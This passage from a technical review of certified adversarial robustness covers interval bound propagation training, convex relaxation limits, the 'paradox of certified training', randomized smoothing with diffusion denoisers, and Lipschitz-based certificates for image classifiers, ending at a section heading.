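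The accuracy of certified networks gave researchers little reason to spend that much. On both reduced ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a certified network made more mistakes on clean images than an adversarially trained network made on attacked images. On reduced ImageNet, the certified network of Xu and colleagues misclassified 83.8% of clean images, while the adversarially trained network of Gowal and colleagues misclassified 70.0% under a PGD attack of radius 1/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified network had a clean error of 53.7%, while the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group had an error of 53.0% under PGD.

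## 2019–2024: why depth and tighter bounds did not bring the expected gains

By 2020, certified training was fast and worked on almost any architecture, but deeper networks and tighter bounds had improved accuracy only a little. Over the next few years, several groups looked for the reasons in the bounds themselves and in how gradient descent behaves when used to optimize them.

### How intervals grow from layer to layer

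In IBP, a linear layer multiplies the interval radii by the absolute values of its weights. The layer multiplies an ordinary signal by the signed weights, so positive and negative contributions partly cancel. With n random weights centred on zero, the signal grows in proportion to √n and the interval in proportion to n.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, worked out what this means for an untrained network. Let n be the fan-in of a layer, which is the number of inputs to each of its units. A ReLU removes half of an interval's width on average if the weights are symmetric around zero. From one layer to the next, the average width therefore grows by the factor

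(n/2) × (average absolute weight)

ReLU networks usually start with He (or Kaiming) initialisation, which draws weights from a normal distribution with variance 2/n to keep ordinary signals at a steady size. The average absolute value of these weights is 2/√(πn), so the growth factor per layer is √(n/π). For n = 100 this is about 5.6, which compounds to about 5,700 over five layers. Growth on that scale would widen an input interval at radius 8/255 from 0.063 to about 360, while the signals inside the network stayed roughly the same size.

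Real layers often have far more than 100 inputs per unit. In CNN7, the number ranges from 27 in the first convolution to 32,768 in the hidden fully connected layer. Xu and colleagues had used a milder initialisation, with a growth factor of √n/4, but even that gives 45 at the largest layer. Multiplying the factors for all the hidden layers after the first gives a total growth factor of more than 100,000. This is why certified training needed long warm-up periods, in which the radius rose slowly from zero. Shi and colleagues describe the warm-up as, in effect, a computationally intensive search for better starting weights.

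They instead set the standard deviation of the weights directly to √(2π)/n, which makes the growth factor exactly 1 for any fan-in n. Residual connections need a further correction because adding two paths adds their interval widths, which doubles the width at each connection. Halving the weights that follow cancels the doubling.

The new initialisation keeps the numbers in a range where gradient descent can work, but it does not make the bounds tighter relative to the signals. For n = 100, the new weights are 5.6 times smaller than He's, so the signals shrink by the same factor as the intervals. Whether an image gets a certificate depends on its margin relative to the width of its interval, and scaling a layer's weights does not change that ratio (apart from the effect of the constants the layers add).

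### Shorter training

Shi and colleagues also found that interval training switches off too many ReLUs. A unit that is off over the whole cube has an output interval of zero width, so training can tighten the bounds by turning units off. On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the ReLUs in a CNN7 without batch normalisation were always off and 7% were always on. Training on Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation had a similar effect.

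Batch normalisation after every layer, including the fully connected one, reduced the share of dead units to 76% and raised the share of always-on units to 21%. Batch normalisation shifts ReLU inputs towards zero, which had loosened linear relaxations but helps with intervals because it counteracts the drift towards dead units.

The other additions are two penalties that act only during the warm-up and fade out as the radius reaches its target:

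- The tightness penalty applies when the average interval width in a layer exceeds twice the width at the input.
- The balance penalty compares the always-on and always-off units by how much the centres of their intervals contribute to the layer's mean and variance. It applies when either contribution is more than twice the other.

The tightness penalty needs batch normalisation, because without it the network could satisfy the penalty by making all its outputs small. The table shows how much each change contributed for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Results are averages over five runs of 160 epochs each.

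| Training | Clean error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without batch normalisation | 57.1% | 69.4% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 57.2% | 69.2% |
| Batch normalisation after every layer | 53.8% | 67.0% |
| The same, with the new initialisation | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| The same, with both penalties but the old initialisation | 52.5% | 66.3% |
| All the changes | 51.7% | 65.6% |

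Batch normalisation accounts for well over half of the improvement. The initialisation slightly worsened the result on its own and helped only with the penalties, as one would expect if it changes the scale of the bounds but not their relative tightness.

The main gain was shorter training. Earlier methods had trained for 2,000 to 3,200 epochs to get their best results. The best run of Shi and colleagues took 160 epochs, or about 2.6 hours on one graphics card, and reached a guaranteed error of 65.03%. Xu and colleagues had reached 66.62% with about 20 times as much computation. On Tiny ImageNet, 80 epochs brought the guaranteed error down from 84.14% to 82.36%.

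Deeper and more elaborate networks did not do better even after training became faster and more stable. On CIFAR-10 with the same training, a wide ResNet had an average guaranteed error of 65.9% and a ResNeXt 66.9%, compared with 65.6% for CNN7. This suggests that slow, unstable training was not the main limit on these architectures.

### The convex relaxation barrier

A tighter bound was the other obvious remedy. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked how much a better bound of the existing kind could achieve. They considered every method that relaxes a network one nonlinear layer at a time, letting each layer's output lie anywhere between a convex lower limit and a concave upper limit. This class includes intervals, zonotopes, CROWN, and Wong and Kolter's dual formula. For a ReLU, the tightest relaxation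 in the class is the triangle, so none of these methods can give a tighter bound than the linear programme that places a triangle at every unstable ReLU.

They also proved that using duality cannot overcome this limit. Some verifiers had started from the dual of the original problem, which keeps the true ReLUs and so seemed likely to give a tighter bound than the dual of the relaxed problem. For ReLUs and most other common activation functions, both duals have the same optimal value as the linear programme.

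In the earlier example with margin 3.5 − h₁ − h₂, the linear programme's bound was one unit too low. If the constant were 2.5, the true minimum would be 0.5 and the network would still be robust. But the linear programme would give −0.5, so no method in the class could certify the input.

Salman and colleagues measured the loss on realistic networks by solving the linear programmes exactly, including separate programmes for the hidden units' bounds. The computation took more than 22 years of processor time in total. They tested networks of several sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some with ordinary training and some with robust training. The exact solution certified only slightly larger radii than Wong and Kolter's fast formula. The smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified one. The exact solution also did little to narrow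 the gap between the guaranteed error and the error under attack. Where a complete verifier could determine the true robust error, most of this gap came from slack in the relaxation.

This was a strong negative result for verification, because solving the same relaxation faster or more cleverly would leave most of the slack in place. It matters less for training, since a network can learn weights for which the relaxation is nearly exact. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) encouraged this directly by adding penalties to training. Its first penalty took the perturbation that is worst for the relaxed network, ran it through the real network, and penalised the difference between the real margin and the bound. In the two-unit example, the relaxed worst case is the point (1, 0), where the real margin is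 1.5 and the bound is 0.5, so the difference is 1. A second penalty, which compared the values of individual units instead of the final margins, worked better. Both raised certified accuracy in all the paper's experiments.

### Ways past the barrier

The class that Salman and colleagues analysed does not include complete verifiers, the semidefinite relaxation, methods based on Lipschitz constants, or randomised smoothing. It also leaves out multi-neuron relaxations, which constrain the outputs of several ReLUs jointly and can rule out combinations that a separate triangle relaxation for each ReLU allows.

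A single ReLU can also have a tighter relaxation than the triangle. The triangle relates the unit's output to its input ẑ, which is a weighted sum of values from the previous layer. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) instead relates the output to each of those values separately. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) is at most 1 + x₂, and h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding the two limits gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which puts the margin at 1.5 or more, the exact answer. In that paper's experiments, a fast algorithm using such limits verified more inputs than the best possible method based on triangles.

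A different approach removes unstable ReLUs, which Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, describe as still the main bottleneck in tightening bounds. They start from an adversarially trained network, use linear functions in place of the unstable ReLUs that loosen the bounds most, and fine-tune the resulting network. Linear functions need no relaxation, so the bounds tighten even without certified training, but the network has fewer nonlinear units for classifying images.

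### The paradox of certified training

Tighter bounds improve verification, but they do not necessarily improve training. Networks trained on interval bounds kept outperforming those trained on tighter bounds, even though researchers expected tighter bounds to produce more robust networks by penalising them less for slack. Jovanović and colleagues called this the paradox of certified training and tested it with five relaxations.

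To measure tightness, they computed the share of images that each relaxation could certify on an ordinary MNIST network as the radius grew, and took the area under that curve. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified them with the same one. "Hybrid box" in the table is exact for linear layers and stable ReLUs but uses a plain interval for unstable ones. The CROWN-IBP variant uses the linear bound on the margins throughout training instead of shifting to intervals.

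| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified accuracy, MNIST, 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Hybrid box | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, linear throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The convolutional networks have three layers for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10. Interval bounds did worse than another method in only one of the six combinations of dataset and architecture tested, trailing CROWN-IBP by 0.7 points on a fully connected network for Fashion-MNIST.

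The comparison between intervals and the hybrid box is particularly informative because the hybrid box is provably tighter. Any image that intervals can certify on a given network, the hybrid box can certify too. It follows that the best network for the hybrid box must have at least as high a certified accuracy as the best network for intervals. An ideal training algorithm would find it, so the shortfall of 3 to 9 points must come from gradient descent getting stuck somewhere worse. (Strictly, this argument covers the images used in training; a network could also do worse on new images because it generalises less well.)

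### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues proposed two properties that could affect how hard a bound is to train on. The first is continuity. A relaxation is continuous if its bound changes without jumps as the weights change.

CROWN's lower bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. Consider a network that computes max(x + w, 0) + 1, where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the only weight. The ReLU is unstable for w between −1 and 1, so CROWN bounds its output z from below with a line, chosen according to which side of zero contains more of the range of its input ẑ = x + w. If w is just below zero, CROWN uses z ≥ 0, and the lower bound on the network's output is 1. If w is just above zero, it uses z ≥ ẑ, and the bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to about 0 as w crosses zero, although the true minimum is 1 on both sides. Gradients on one side of the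 jump don't reflect the bound on the other, so a small training step can move the network into a much worse region and leave it there.

The hybrid box also has jumps where an unstable ReLU becomes stable and the relaxation switches from an interval to the exact value. Intervals are always continuous. Wong and Kolter's relaxation is continuous too, because its two parallel lines converge to the true ReLU as either end of the input range approaches zero.

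The second property, sensitivity, describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Suppose all the first-layer weights move a distance t along the direction of the gradient. With intervals, each bound is a piecewise linear function of t. With Wong and Kolter's relaxation, every unstable ReLU multiplies the signal by u/(u − ℓ), which is itself a ratio of two quantities that depend on t. These ratios accumulate from layer to layer, and the final bound is a ratio of polynomials. Jovanović and colleagues define sensitivity as the highest degree that these polynomials can reach. For layers of M units it is

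2 × 3ᴮ × Mᴮ⁺¹

where B is the number of hidden layers minus one. For two hidden layers of 100 units this gives 60,000, while for intervals the degree is always 1. A function of high degree can have many bumps and dips in which gradient descent gets trapped.

The 60,000 is an upper limit, and the polynomials in a real network may be much simpler. The group therefore plotted the bounds of actual networks as the weights changed. The plots showed jumps for CROWN, CROWN-IBP and the hybrid box, and a strongly curved loss for Wong and Kolter's relaxation from early in training. Intervals gave a smooth, nearly straight line. The ranking of the methods also stayed the same when the group changed the initialisation, learning rate, optimiser and type of regularisation.

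Intervals perform best of the five relaxations and are the only one that is both continuous and insensitive. This fits the explanation, but the two properties do not account for the order of the other four. CROWN-IBP is discontinuous and highly sensitive, yet on the convolutional MNIST network it beat Wong and Kolter's relaxation, which is sensitive but continuous, by almost 6 points. With so few relaxations to compare, other differences between them could matter too.

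Jovanović and colleagues tested this more directly by modifying relaxations to repair one defect at a time, but repairing one property usually damaged another. For example, always using the line z ≥ ẑ for unstable units in CROWN stops the switching between lines, but it creates a new jump where a unit becomes always off. Extending that line to units that are always off restores continuity but loosens the bound considerably. Both versions trained worse networks than the original CROWN, and no modification beat intervals.

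They also deliberately loosened the intervals before each ReLU. Certified accuracy on MNIST was 85.4% with extra slack of 0.01 on each side, 73.4% with 2, and close to chance with 5. When the slack instead jumped between zero and a maximum of 2, accuracy was 78.3%, provided the jumps were infrequent. The lower average slack evidently mattered more than the occasional jump. Tighter intervals therefore help when the damage to the other properties is small enough.

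The paradox also has a known exception on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where Shi and colleagues report a guaranteed error of 47.15% for their improved interval training, against 43.61% for CROWN-IBP with linear bounds kept to the end of training. At a small radius fewer ReLUs are unstable, so a linear relaxation has fewer places to introduce error, while the extra constraints that intervals impose on the network still reduce accuracy.

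### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and bumps in the loss are what hold tighter relaxations back, smoothing them out should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over many slightly perturbed copies of the weights:

smoothed loss at θ = average of L(θ + noise), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

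This noise is added to the weights, and only during training, unlike PixelDP's. Averaging over it makes any loss continuous and differentiable, provided the loss does not grow too fast, and makes local minima shallower. But σ must be chosen carefully. On a small convolutional network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in CROWN's loss, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

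Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the group tried two approximations. PGPE, a method from reinforcement learning, evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite perturbations of the weights, then moves the weights in the directions that lowered it. It needs no gradients, so it can use relaxations that can't be differentiated, but it requires hundreds of evaluations per step. Some runs took more than a week on eight graphics cards for networks with only 5,000 to 7,000 parameters. Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the ordinary gradients at two perturbed points. This only doubles the computation, but RGS is not guaranteed to follow the smoothed loss where the original loss has jumps.

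Ordinary training of a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 gave a certified accuracy of 37.7% with intervals and 36.7% with CROWN. PGPE reversed the order, giving 34.1% with intervals and 39.0% with CROWN. A complete verifier certified all these networks, so the differences reflect the trained networks and not the relaxation used to check them. This is the best evidence that the paradox comes from optimisation, since only the optimisation method changed between the two comparisons.

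The next table gives certified accuracy for CROWN with RGS on several networks. MTL-IBP, a later method, combines the interval loss with the loss on attacked images.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Parameters | IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | three layers | 6,800 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 41.1% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | five layers | 281,000 | 45.4% | 53.2% | 54.9% | 53.8% |
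| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | five layers, wide | 1.25 million | not reported | not reported | 59.3% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 17.2 million | 56.0% | not reported | not reported | 63.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | five layers | 1.17 million | 13.9% | not reported | 19.7% | 18.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | five layers | not reported | 87.7% | not reported | 87.0% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | five layers | not reported | 29.1% | not reported | 25.3% | 29.6% |

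At small radii, tight bounds with smoothing beat every other method on the same network. With this combination, the wide five-layer network even outperformed an interval-trained CNN7 with about 14 times as many parameters. Most of the five-layer network's gain over intervals came from the tight bounds, since CROWN without smoothing was already 7.8 points ahead (second row) and smoothing added 1.7. The paradox at this radius seems to be confined to the very small network.

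The results were weaker at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN with RGS was almost 4 points behind intervals. When training started from the weights of an interval-trained network, it improved on that network slightly, from 29.1% to 29.3%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large radius makes many more ReLUs unstable, so a network has to be drastically simplified before it can be certified, which training with intervals does but training with CROWN does not. If they are right, the rough loss is only part of the problem at 8/255, so smoothing it cannot close the gap.

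They also could not test the method on CNN7. RGS itself would have been feasible, but CROWN's bounds for all the hidden units take too much computation on a network of that size. Interval-based methods can still make up for their looser bounds by using a larger network, as MTL-IBP's 63.2% on CNN7 shows.

### What interval training does to a network

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied the simplification that intervals impose by measuring how tight the intervals are. They divided the width of the smallest box that contains the network's true outputs by the width of the box that interval arithmetic computes layer by layer. A tightness of 1 means that the intervals are exact.

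For a network of linear layers, both widths are easy to compute. The true width comes from multiplying the weight matrices and then taking absolute values, and the interval width comes from taking absolute values before multiplying. If the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, as in the earlier example, and the second adds the results, the true range is −2 to 2 but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. The tightness is therefore ½. For a ReLU network, the group applied the same measure to the linear function the network computes near a given image.

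A linear network with random weights and one wide hidden layer of d units has a tightness of about 1.25/√d. For 100 units, the tightness is about an eighth, and each further hidden layer of the same width multiplies it by another eighth. At the start of training, more width and more depth both make intervals looser. Mao and colleagues proved that interval training then improves the tightness of deep linear networks if they are wide enough. Their experiments on ReLU networks agreed with the theory, and wider networks achieved better results.

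They also derived the conditions under which the intervals are exact. In the linear case, all paths from a given input value to a given output must have the same overall sign. A pixel that raises a class's score through some hidden units may not lower it through others. In the example, x₂ breaks this rule because it enters one hidden unit with a plus and the other with a minus. Ordinary image classifiers depend heavily on such opposing contributions. A filter that responds to edges, for instance, compares neighbouring pixels, and later layers combine many overlapping filters. A network whose paths must agree in sign can use far fewer of these combinations, which helps explain why interval training lowers clean accuracy so much.

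Depth makes the restriction harder to satisfy, because each new layer adds paths that must agree with all the others. Extra width also adds paths, but it gives the network more units to build compatible features. This fits the results for CNN7, a fairly wide network of moderate depth that has been hard to beat with deeper designs. However, Mao and colleagues found that high tightness was neither necessary nor sufficient for high certified accuracy. Training therefore doesn't have to make the intervals exact, and a stronger verifier can complete the proof.

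### What intervals can express in principle

A network with tight intervals can still be a good classifier, as Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance τ > 0, there is a single ReLU network for which interval arithmetic gives the minimum and maximum of f to within τ on every box in the region, whatever its size.

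Cubes of radius 8/255 around CIFAR-10 images of different classes never meet, so a continuous function can separate them with a margin. The theorem therefore implies that some network classifies every image in the dataset correctly and can be certified with intervals on all of them at 8/255. Jovanović and colleagues cite the theorem to show how far trained networks are from the theoretical limit.

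Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. This does not contradict the earlier approximation theorem, which constructs a network to suit a function and tolerance fixed in advance. In the 2021 theorem, the requirement is chosen after the network, so it can exploit whatever slack that network has left.

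The same paper proves a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no such network can classify with an interval proof at that radius, even if the network is chosen to fit those points. This does not contradict the approximation theorem, because that theorem allows networks with more layers. Interval certificates therefore need some depth, even though in practice each layer tends to make the bounds looser.

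Tighter relaxations also have limits. *Expressivity of ReLU Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), by Baader, Müller and colleagues, examines which functions a ReLU network can represent so that a relaxation analyses it exactly. Tighter relaxations allow this for more functions of one variable than intervals do. But for some very simple functions of several variables, no ReLU network can be analysed exactly, even with the triangle relaxation.

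The triangle relaxation is loose even for the maximum of two numbers, which a network can compute as x + max(y − x, 0). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible output is 1. The input to the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle allows the ReLU's output to be as large as (y − x + 1)/2. Adding x gives (x + y + 1)/2, which can reach 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 2. A different network for the same function may give tighter bounds on some input boxes, but no ReLU network that computes the maximum makes the triangle relaxation exact on all of them.

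This is again compatible with universal approximation, which guarantees bounds only to within a tolerance. A network can approximate the maximum with an error of 0.001 and have interval bounds of similar accuracy, but the error can never be zero. For a classifier whose classes are well separated, an error of 0.001 makes no difference. The impossibility of exact analysis is therefore a poor explanation for low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

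Network size is a more plausible explanation. The proof of the approximation theorem builds a network from small bumps placed on a grid across the input space. For MNIST's 784 input values, a grid with only two points along each dimension has 2⁷⁸⁴ points, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem does not show that a network of practical size could achieve the approximation, that gradient descent could find it, or that it would classify new images correctly.

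### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations can analyse the maximum exactly because they can constrain the units jointly. However, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that these relaxations do not remove the barrier altogether. Even the tightest possible relaxation that treats a fixed number of neurons and layers jointly is inexact for some ReLU networks.

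But multi-neuron relaxations are less limited than single-neuron ones. Adding a polynomial number of suitably designed ReLUs that leave the network's function unchanged can make a multi-neuron relaxation exact. No such addition makes the triangle relaxation exact. Splitting the input region into convex pieces can also make the analysis exact, and multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces.

Verifiers already use multi-neuron relaxations. MN-BAB, the complete verifier that Balauca and colleagues used, combines them with a search over the states of unstable ReLUs. Training with them is harder because the bounds have to be recomputed for every image at every step, and Jovanović and colleagues ruled them out because they required too much computation. PGPE could in principle train with them because it does not need their gradients. The closest experiment so far used α-CROWN, a version of CROWN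 that adjusts the lower lines for each image, on an MNIST network with 1,100 parameters. At radius 0.1, it raised certified accuracy from 85.00% with plain CROWN to 85.15%.

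## 2019–2026: 2-norm certificates reach ImageNet but lose strength in the infinity norm

PixelDP had certified an ImageNet classifier in 2018, but only against very small 2-norm changes. The radii then grew quickly, and by 2022 a classifier protected by noise could be certified on 71% of ImageNet test images at a 2-norm radius of 0.5. A second family of methods, which limits how fast a network's output can change, produced ImageNet certificates from 2023 and scaled to networks of two billion parameters in 2026. Both families are designed for the 2-norm, but their certificates can be converted to the infinity norm. At small radii the converted certificates have beaten those from interval training. At larger radii they fall behind, partly because of a problem that worsens as the number of input values grows.

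### Voting under noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value of the image and returns the class that f gives most often across noisy copies. PixelDP averaged the classifier's scores instead of counting votes.

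Suppose f returns the winning class with probability p and the runner-up with probability q. Then g gives the same answer for every change with a 2-norm below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With two classes, q is 1 − p, and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p). At σ = 0.5, a 90% vote gives a radius of 0.64, a 99% vote gives 1.16 and a 99.9% vote gives 1.55.

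The new formula certifies much larger radii than PixelDP's analysis of the same noise. At a σ of about 0.25, it gives a radius of 0.21 for an 80% vote, while PixelDP could not certify more than 0.145 even with a unanimous vote.

The proof looks for the least favourable base classifier. All that anybody knows about f is how often it votes for each class when the noise is centred on the image x. Among all the classifiers with those votes, the one that loses most when an attacker moves the image by δ is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its vote for the winning class falls from p to

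Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹. The answer is safe as long as this stays above one half, and that holds exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example with σ = 0.5 and a 90% vote, a change of length 0.64 moves the bell curve by 1.28 standard deviations and brings the worst-case vote down to 50%.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula gives the largest radius that can be certified without knowing more about f. For any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same votes at x but a different winning class at the changed image. So the changes that Gaussian smoothing can certify from the votes alone form exactly a 2-norm ball.

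### The price of a certificate

Like PixelDP, the method estimates its probabilities by sampling. It first takes 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 more to calculate a lower confidence limit on that class's share of the vote. If the limit is above one half, it replaces p in the formula. Otherwise, the method abstains. For a 90% vote at σ = 0.5, using the limit lowers the radius only from 0.64 to about 0.63.

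The sample size matters much more when the vote is nearly unanimous. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, because the sample might have missed a few dissenting votes. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about 3.2σ.

Certifying one image on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At that speed, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about two months, so Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500. With that sample size, the ImageNet accuracies have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little.

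Prediction without a certificate is far quicker. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, was right on 65% of ImageNet images and abstained on 12%. An attacker just inside the certified radius cannot change the answer but can push the vote so close to even that the classifier abstains.

Each smoothing certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) argues that even this risk rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take many more samples. The second claim seems overstated, because when all the votes agree, cutting the risk to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same radius. The sampling that smoothing needs even at the 0.1% level is a bigger drawback than the risk of error.

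### Smoothing and convex relaxation on the same network

The 2018 comparison of PixelDP with RobustOpt had used two very different networks. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with convex relaxation in the 2-norm using the same architecture for both, a small ResNet that Wong and Kolter's group had trained with the convex relaxation on CIFAR-10. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. With a 110-layer ResNet as the base classifier, it certified more at every radius.

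The gain therefore did not come only from larger networks. In Cohen and colleagues' explanation, training on the relaxation drives many filters to zero, while a base classifier for smoothing can use its full capacity. The comparison covers only the 2-norm, and smoothing's guarantee has a small chance of error, whereas the relaxation's is certain.

### ImageNet accuracy from 2019 to 2025

Smoothing works only if the base classifier copes with noise. Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training. (Four of the seven had also worked on the convex relaxation barrier.) Their attack is aimed at the averaged classifier. It looks for the changed image x′ within a 2-norm ball around x that maximises

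−log( average over the noise of F(x′ + noise) )

where F is the score that the base classifier gives to the correct class. Training then uses noisy copies of that image. The order of the logarithm and the average is important. An earlier attack averaged the losses instead, which amounts to looking for an image that fools the base classifier in spite of the noise, and Cohen and colleagues had found it ineffective. During training, between one and eight noisy copies were enough to estimate the average.

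Adversarial training makes the base classifier's votes more consistent, and the certificate depends on those votes. At a 2-norm radius of 0.5, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56% with the same ResNet-50 architecture.

The next large gain came from diffusion models, image generators that learn to reverse the gradual addition of Gaussian noise to pictures. They are therefore already very good at removing the kind of noise that smoothing adds. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) put such a model in front of an ordinary image classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the two networks together can serve as f, and neither needs further training.

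The only technical step is to match the noise levels. At each stage of its process, a diffusion model expects an image multiplied by √α plus noise of variance 1 − α. Scaling the smoothed image by √α gives the right mixture at the stage where

σ² = (1 − α)/α

with σ measured on the diffusion model's own pixel scale. The model then estimates the clean picture in a single step. Generating pictures from scratch works better with hundreds of small steps, but here a single step gave higher accuracy as well as saving time. Carlini and colleagues suggested that each extra step adds new noise and destroys information about the original.

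The table gives certified accuracy on full-size ImageNet at several 2-norm radii, with the clean accuracy of the same network in brackets. DRT, a 2021 method, trains a group of networks to make a combined prediction.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, 2018 | 16% (33%) | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 29% (57%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) |
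| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 56% (65%) | 43% (54%) | 37% (54%) | 27% (40%) | 20% (40%) |
| DRT, 2021 | 46.8% (52.2%) | 44.4% (55.2%) | 39.8% (49.8%) | 30.4% (49.8%) | 23.4% (49.8%) |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

At radius 0.5, the diffusion method's certified accuracy was 14 points higher than the previous best, and clean accuracy improved even more. Much of the gain probably came from the classifier, a 305-million-parameter network that classifies 88.6% of clean images correctly and was trained on more data than the ResNet-50s. The denoiser has another 552 million parameters. Smoothing lets a certified classifier benefit from general progress in image recognition, which interval training has never been able to do.

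The lead disappears at radius 1.5, and at 3.0 the method is 10 points behind DRT. Some of that drop may be due to sampling. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image on ImageNet, so at σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence, a certificate at radius 3.0 allows at most three votes (0.03%) for other classes. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, it would allow about 0.1%. Using more copies would have been slow, though. The paper gives a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card, so 10,000 copies would take about four hours per certificate, or eight minutes if the figure is for a batch of 32.

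Another cause lies in the denoiser. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that the denoised picture equals

original + σ × (true noise − estimated noise)

so any error in the estimate is multiplied by σ. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the denoised pictures drifted further from the originals as σ grew, both in 2-norm distance and in a measure of how different they look. A classifier trained on clean photographs therefore meets unfamiliar inputs exactly where large radii require the most noise.

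Hedayatnia and colleagues adapt the classifier because retraining the diffusion model would take a lot of computation. They use gradient steps to find noise that makes the denoised image as hard as possible to classify, then train the classifier on the resulting images. They claim the best 2-norm certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *DiffSmooth* (2023) had earlier claimed better results than eight other methods. It combines a diffusion model with base classifiers already trained for smoothing, and adds a local smoothing step that brings the denoised copies of an image closer together. Both methods need a specially trained classifier, which is less convenient than using an ordinary one unchanged.

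### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Lipschitz-constrained networks get their certificates without sampling. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance s never moves the output by more than L × s. If someone knows L for a network's scores, the certificate follows from the ordinary prediction. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, state the rule for any norm. In the 2-norm, the prediction cannot change within a radius of

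(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

The √2 arises because the attacker does best by splitting the movement between lowering one score and raising the other. In the infinity norm, both scores can move by the full amount, so 2 replaces √2. With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the radius is 0.49 if L refers to the 2-norm and 0.35 if it refers to the infinity norm.

One run of the network gives both the answer and a certificate that holds with certainty. However, L is hard to determine and keep small. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers (1 for a ReLU) always gives a valid L, but for an ordinary network the product is usually far too large to be useful.

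### Why orthogonal layers suit the 2-norm

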